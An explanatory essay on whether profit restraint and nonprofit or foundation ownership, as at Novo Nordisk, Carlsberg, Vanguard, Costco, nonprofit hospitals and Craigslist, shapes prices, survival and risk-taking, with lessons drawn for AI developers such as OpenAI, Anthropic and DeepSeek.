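In Denmark, foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Typically, the founder irrevocably gave the foundation a controlling stake. The foundation spends its dividends on research, art or other causes, and its charter often obliges it to keep the company going. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish employment, half of the country's research and development and 70% of the value of its stock market.

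Nonprofit control of a company resembles the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake much more than DeepSeek's pricing, because it limits who receives the profit, not how much the company earns. Eldar and Ørberg argue in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* that Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex try to make as much money as their competitors so that their owners have more to give away. For years, Novo Nordisk's American list price for the diabetes drug Ozempic was nearly $1,000 a month. Melissa Barber and colleagues calculated in *Estimated Sustainable Cost-Based Prices for Diabetes Medicines* (2024) that a month's supply could cost less than $5 to make. Insurers negotiate large discounts, but this is still not near-cost pricing.

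In other cases, a nonprofit controls a business so that the business itself serves a social purpose. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring moved it from this model towards Novo Nordisk's. Their Bloomberg Law article makes the same comparison and treats Anthropic's governance as more centred on its mission, according to Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*. The Danish evidence is therefore more relevant to OpenAI's future than to Anthropic's.

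Foundation-owned companies seem to last longer than others. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the others. Foundation-owned companies also borrow less, which should help them through bad years, as the models of survival predict.

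Much of that gap may have nothing to do with who owns the company. A founder might hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so one that fails at ten never gets the chance to become foundation-owned. Suppose 1,000 companies start up, 200 of them reach the age of 30, and the founders of 50 of those then give them to foundations. All 50 foundation-owned companies survived their first 30 years, compared with 150 of the other 950, or 16%, even though the foundations didn't own them during that time.

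Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and point to survival at later ages. Of the companies that reached age 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest. But they count a takeover as a disappearance, so a start-up that Google bought for $10 billion would count as a failure, and a foundation that won't sell makes a takeover almost impossible. Foundation-owned companies were also not significantly less likely to disappear than family-owned ones.

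### Their profits and growth

Most studies find that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others. Thomsen found no significant difference in return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything a company owns, among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies found that the large ones did better than other large companies and the small ones did worse than other small companies.

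The most favourable result comes from *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), which studied 296 listed companies worldwide, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than comparable companies and spent more on buildings and equipment. Schröder and Thomsen accept that founders with promising companies are more likely to choose a foundation, but reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, long enough for a head start to fade. That is reasonable for most advantages, though a famous brand can last longer.

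Companies that switch to foundation ownership offer a better test, because researchers can follow the same company before and after the switch. Johan Kuhn and Steen Thomsen compared Danish companies that switched with similar ones that didn't, and found no significant effect on performance. They could have missed a small effect. In Germany, share prices rose when foundations announced they were reducing their stakes, and didn't change significantly when foundations announced increases. Investors there seem to like foundations slightly less than other owners.

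A small group at Copenhagen Business School did much of this research, with money from the kind of foundations it studies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that nine such foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the survival study. The funding isn't a reason to dismiss the work, and some of the results are unflattering to foundation ownership, particularly on growth.

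Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012, while others grew by 6.7%. Over twelve years, that compounds to 76% compared with 118%. Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, found a similar gap among 204 matched pairs of companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly, and the gap was nearly 4 points among the fastest growers. Profitability and growth in staff didn't differ significantly. Foundation-owned companies probably grow more slowly because a foundation with most of its wealth in one company has a lot to lose from a risky expansion.

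A brewer can tolerate a gap of two percentage points. Block and Fathollahi note that speed matters far more in winner-take-all digital markets. If foundation ownership made an AI developer even moderately more cautious about expanding, the resulting disadvantage could be much larger than any in the European data.

A charitable owner won't necessarily tolerate its company falling behind a rival. Novo Nordisk led the market for weight-loss drugs, then lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly. In 2025 it replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts, and its foundation forced out most of the independent directors after complaining that the board had reacted too slowly.

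### Capital and risk under foundation ownership

The need for outside money can also lead a foundation to change its rules. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares until 2007, when it changed its charter to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes. This allowed Carlsberg to issue many more shares, which it did in 2008 to help buy part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. OpenAI similarly gave investors better terms while its nonprofit kept control.

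A foundation can keep control of a company for a long time while outside shareholders own most of its capital. Sweden's Wallenberg foundations have more than half the votes in Investor AB but only 23% of its capital. Outside shareholders may still change how a company behaves. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 3.4 percentage points lower than unlisted ones, and invested much less. They suggest that pressure for quick earnings could be responsible. But the companies that chose to list may already have been different before they listed, so the finding is only weak evidence that outside shareholders would change how Anthropic and OpenAI behave.

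Some evidence suggests that foundation owners benefit other people. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher on environmental and social measures than similar companies between 2003 and 2020. Those scores mostly cover issues such as emissions and working conditions, which are very different from catastrophic risk.

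Banks are more like AI developers in this respect, because a reckless bank can hurt people who never dealt with it. Thomsen describes a study of Norwegian banks from 1985 to 2002, in which savings banks without owners earned 0.88% a year on their assets and shareholder-owned banks earned 0.32%. The ownerless banks had been more cautious, and did significantly better in the banking crisis of 1988–92. In Italy, however, foundation-owned banks had more bad loans and less capital than other banks. Local politicians dominated their foundations' boards. Weakening the profit motive lets managers be more careful, but it also lets them pursue other goals.

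Outside supervision may matter as much as the form of ownership. HistPhil (2025) compares the OpenAI Foundation with the charitable trust that has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for about a century, and concludes that such control serves the public only "under relentless external scrutiny". When the Hershey trust tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block the sale. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has supervisors of this kind.

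### Vanguard and its rivals

Vanguard comes much closer to pricing at cost. John Bogle set up the American fund manager in 1975 so that the funds it manages would own it. Investors own the funds, which pay roughly what it costs to run them, and there are no other shareholders to collect a profit. Vanguard's average annual fee has fallen from around 0.7% of an investor's money in the 1970s to 0.07% in early 2025, or $7 a year on $10,000.

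By then Vanguard managed about $10 trillion, so raising its fees by a tenth of a percentage point would have brought in another $10 billion a year if its investors had stayed. But Vanguard's investors own it, so the money would ultimately have belonged to the same people who paid it. Vanguard therefore has much less to gain from a high price than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek's customers don't own it, and nothing in its structure stops it from raising prices, as it did in August.

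The research on rivals' fees mostly concerns cheap index funds, which copy a market index instead of choosing shares. Vanguard opened the first one for ordinary investors in 1976. In *Indexing and Active Fund Management* (2016), Martijn Cremers, Miguel Ferreira and colleagues studied 32 countries and found that funds whose managers choose shares charged less where they faced more competition from cheap index funds. They used changes in pension laws that increased the supply of index funds in some countries to check that the competition was causing the lower fees.

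Yang Sun found in *Index Fund Entry and Financial Product Market Competition* (2021) that when cheap index funds entered the American market, competing funds sold directly to investors cut their fees, but those sold through brokers raised them. This was probably because the customers who cared about price left, and those who remained would tolerate a higher fee. A closed AI developer could likewise respond to cheap open models by charging more to the companies that find it hardest to switch.

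Competition also lowered fund fees very slowly. Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson's *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2004) compares funds that all tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In 2000, 24 years after Vanguard's fund opened, the cheapest charged less than 0.1% a year and the most expensive charged 2.68%. The average fee on American share funds, weighted by the money in them, fell from 1.04% in 1996 to 0.40% in 2024, largely because investors moved to cheaper funds. DeepSeek's rivals cut their prices within weeks, so AI customers probably watch prices more closely than fund investors did.

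Vanguard needed little money to start. It sought $150 million for its first index fund and raised about $11 million. That was enough because a fund that copies a public index doesn't have to develop a replacement every few months. An AI developer that returned all its surplus to customers would have nothing left for its next model. Vanguard also grew mainly in one country, under one set of regulators.

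Vanguard's low fees did not stop a for-profit rival from undercutting it. In 2018 Fidelity launched index funds with no fee, hoping to sell those customers other services. Amazon or Google could similarly undercut DeepSeek by offering AI models for free to help sell their other services.

Low fees have made Vanguard one of the largest shareholders in most big American companies, including many that compete with one another. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that such overlapping ownership raised airline ticket prices by 3–7%. Other economists dispute the estimate. Even so, a company that charges almost nothing can gain a great deal of power, and this would be more worrying in AI than in index funds.

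### Costco's ceiling on markups

The American retailer Costco has long limited its markup to about 14% on other companies' brands and 15% on its own. Supermarkets often add 25% or more. Measured the same way, DeepSeek's ten-month rule is a markup of 500% on the cost of its machines, assuming they last five years, though DeepSeek, unlike Costco, has to pay for research out of its markup.

Customers must buy a membership to shop at Costco, and its low prices make that membership worth more. In its 2025 financial year, members paid $5.3 billion in fees, equal to about half of the company's operating profit of $10.4 billion.

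The earlier price-cut example can show why. Each unit still costs $2, and the buyer, now a single shopper, still buys 10 fewer units for each extra dollar in price.

| Price per unit | Units bought | Profit on goods | Most the shopper would pay for membership | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 40 | $160 | $80 | $240 |
| $4 | 60 | $120 | $180 | $300 |
| $2 | 80 | $0 | $320 | $320 |

Without a membership fee, the shop's most profitable price is still $6, which earns it $160. If it charges a fee, it can sell at cost and earn $320, an arrangement economists call a two-part tariff. A profit-maximizing shop might therefore choose the same low prices as a generous one and differ only in the size of its fee.

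Shoppers differ in how much they gain from shopping at Costco, so no single membership fee can capture all of it. The basic American membership costs $65 a year, and around nine in ten members renew, so most of them probably get considerably more than $65 of value. If Costco raised its prices by 1% and lost no sales, it would earn another $2.7 billion a year. Costco is probably giving up some short-run profit in return for loyalty.

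Costco's shareholders have benefited greatly from this. In 2005 an analyst complained that it was better to be a Costco employee or customer than a shareholder. Over the next 20 years, Costco's shares rose about twentyfold, compared with about fivefold for the S&P 500.

An AI developer could copy Costco by charging an annual fee for access to tokens at cost. Developers' current monthly subscriptions work differently because the fee also covers usage, so a heavy user can cost more than they pay. Costco also sells much of its stock before it has to pay the supplier, whereas a developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it sells any tokens. The developer's model may also be surpassed within three months, much faster than a warehouse becomes outdated.

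Low prices at Costco don't seem to bring prices down elsewhere. In *Competing with Costco and Sam's Club* (2014), Charles Courtemanche and Art Carden compared grocery prices across American cities and found that existing shops tended to charge more after Costco arrived. The shops may have competed by improving their service and quality. Costco also chooses where to open, so prices may have risen partly because those cities were getting richer.

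### Hospitals and nursing homes

Hansmann's theory is that limits on profit protect buyers who can't judge quality. It has been tested longest in American health care. A nonprofit hospital resembles an AI developer with a mission charter or a strict cap on returns.

P. J. Devereaux and colleagues combined 15 studies covering about 38 million patients in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Studies Comparing Mortality Rates of Private For-Profit and Private Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002). The risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals, so if 50 of every 1,000 patients died in a nonprofit hospital, 51 would die in a for-profit one. That would mean many more deaths across a whole country, but differences between patients could easily produce a gap this small.

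*Comparing Hospital Quality at For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), by Mark McClellan and Douglas Staiger, found that elderly heart-attack patients died at higher rates in for-profit hospitals on average. Much of the gap disappeared when the study compared hospitals in the same area, so location seems to explain part of it. *Hospital Ownership and Cost and Quality of Care* (2001), by Frank Sloan and colleagues, found no significant difference in how patients fared, although Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid more when patients went to for-profit hospitals.

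In *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes* (2014), Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar ones that didn't. Profit margins improved more at the hospitals that switched, while death rates showed no significant difference. These conversions are the closest parallel in medicine to OpenAI's removal of its cap, and they seem to have had little effect on patients, though harm could have taken longer to appear than the study lasted.

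One explanation is that nonprofit hospitals don't restrain themselves much. Cory Capps, Dennis Carlton and Guy David found in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (2020) that nonprofit hospitals were no more likely than for-profit ones to use greater market power to provide more charity care. The owners' legal status may matter less than how hard someone presses for profit.

Private equity firms press hard for profit. They buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied 1,674 American nursing homes bought by such firms. These homes took in healthier patients, so simply comparing their death rates with those of other homes would be misleading. The researchers instead compared patients by how close they lived to a private-equity home, since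 people tend to choose a nearby home and some ended up in a private-equity one mainly because of where they lived. For those patients, private-equity ownership raised the death rate by about 11%. Homes also employed fewer nurses after the purchase and did worse on inspections.

Gupta and colleagues' estimate covers only short-stay Medicare patients whose choice of nursing home depended on distance. In *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality* (2019), Sean Shenghsiu Huang and John Bowblis found no significant difference in quality between private equity and other for-profit homes for long-stay residents in Ohio. Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so Gupta and colleagues mainly show what very strong pressure for profit can do, not that nonprofit ownership would have saved the patients.

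For AI, this suggests watching how urgently a company needs money as well as what its charter says. A public benefit corporation with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's may be under more financial pressure than an ordinary company with cash to spare. The comparison is limited, because nursing homes have inspectors and enough deaths occurred for researchers to analyse, while a single AI catastrophe would not provide such data.

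### Craigslist and local newspapers

Restraint can also hurt people who aren't customers. Craigslist, whose owners fought eBay in court to keep it mostly free, charges only for certain listings, such as job advertisements in some cities. Those fees made it very profitable. The research firm AIM Group estimated its 2018 revenue at about $1 billion, and it had only around 50 employees.

American newspapers had long used classified advertising to help pay for reporting. In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu measured how newspapers responded as Craigslist spread from city to city. Newspapers that depended heavily on classified advertising cut their classified rates by about a fifth more than other newspapers did, and raised subscription prices by about 3%. They estimated that Craigslist saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers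 sold roughly $130 billion of classified advertising over the same years, so the savings were fairly modest.

*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (2024), by Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin, examines how Craigslist affected newsrooms. It uses the site's arrival in different places between 1995 and 2009 to compare newspapers that relied on classified advertisements with those that didn't. The more exposed newspapers lost more staff, especially editors covering politics. Their political coverage shrank and their readership fell, and people didn't make up for it by getting more news elsewhere. There was also some evidence that voters became more partisan.

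A free product benefits its users, but it can take away revenue that was paying for something else. Open models could take away revenue that funds closed developers' safety research, or the websites whose writing the models learned from.

The research compares places that had Craigslist with places that didn't have it yet. It includes no case where Craigslist charged $20 for every listing, so it doesn't show that the company's restraint caused the damage. Even at that price, Craigslist would have been far cheaper than a newspaper, and free competitors would probably have appeared. Most of the harm may have come from cheap online advertising, whoever sold it.

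The comparison with AI is also imperfect because cuts at a newspaper were easy to see. Closed AI developers can still raise plenty of money. If that changed, they might cut safety teams first, and outsiders would find those cuts harder to notice than a thinner newspaper.

### Companies missing from the evidence

Vanguard and Costco are famous because they succeeded. Kmart ran a warehouse club chain, Pace, on much the same principles as Costco and got rid of it in the early 1990s, but hardly anyone cites Pace as evidence about low markups. Companies that drop their restraint, such as the software firms that tightened their licences once they had grown, can also be left out of the evidence.

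A fairer test would follow every company that adopted some form of restraint. The new nonprofit health insurers funded under the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 allow something close to this. The government lent them about $2.4 billion in total, and they had to use any surplus for their members' benefit. Twenty-three of them began selling insurance, but only three were still operating by 2021.

Many had set their premiums too low and attracted sicker customers than they expected. They couldn't sell shares to cover the losses, and the government paid only a small part of the compensation insurers had counted on. Large commercial insurers also lost money in the same markets, but they could withdraw and rely on income from their other businesses. Their position looks much like that of a small AI developer with low prices competing against Google, except that the developer can at least see what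 its customers cost to serve.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI companies. DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that gave away its weights and prospered. Stability AI, a British company, also released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, openly in 2022 and became famous almost at once. By early 2024 it was short of cash, and its founder resigned that March. New investors rescued it a few months later.

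Closed developers also fail. In the same month, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American start-up that had raised more than $1.5 billion and kept its main models private. Nobody has yet counted how many AI companies started with each approach, so the success of DeepSeek or Anthropic is very weak evidence of the odds for the next company that tries to copy it.
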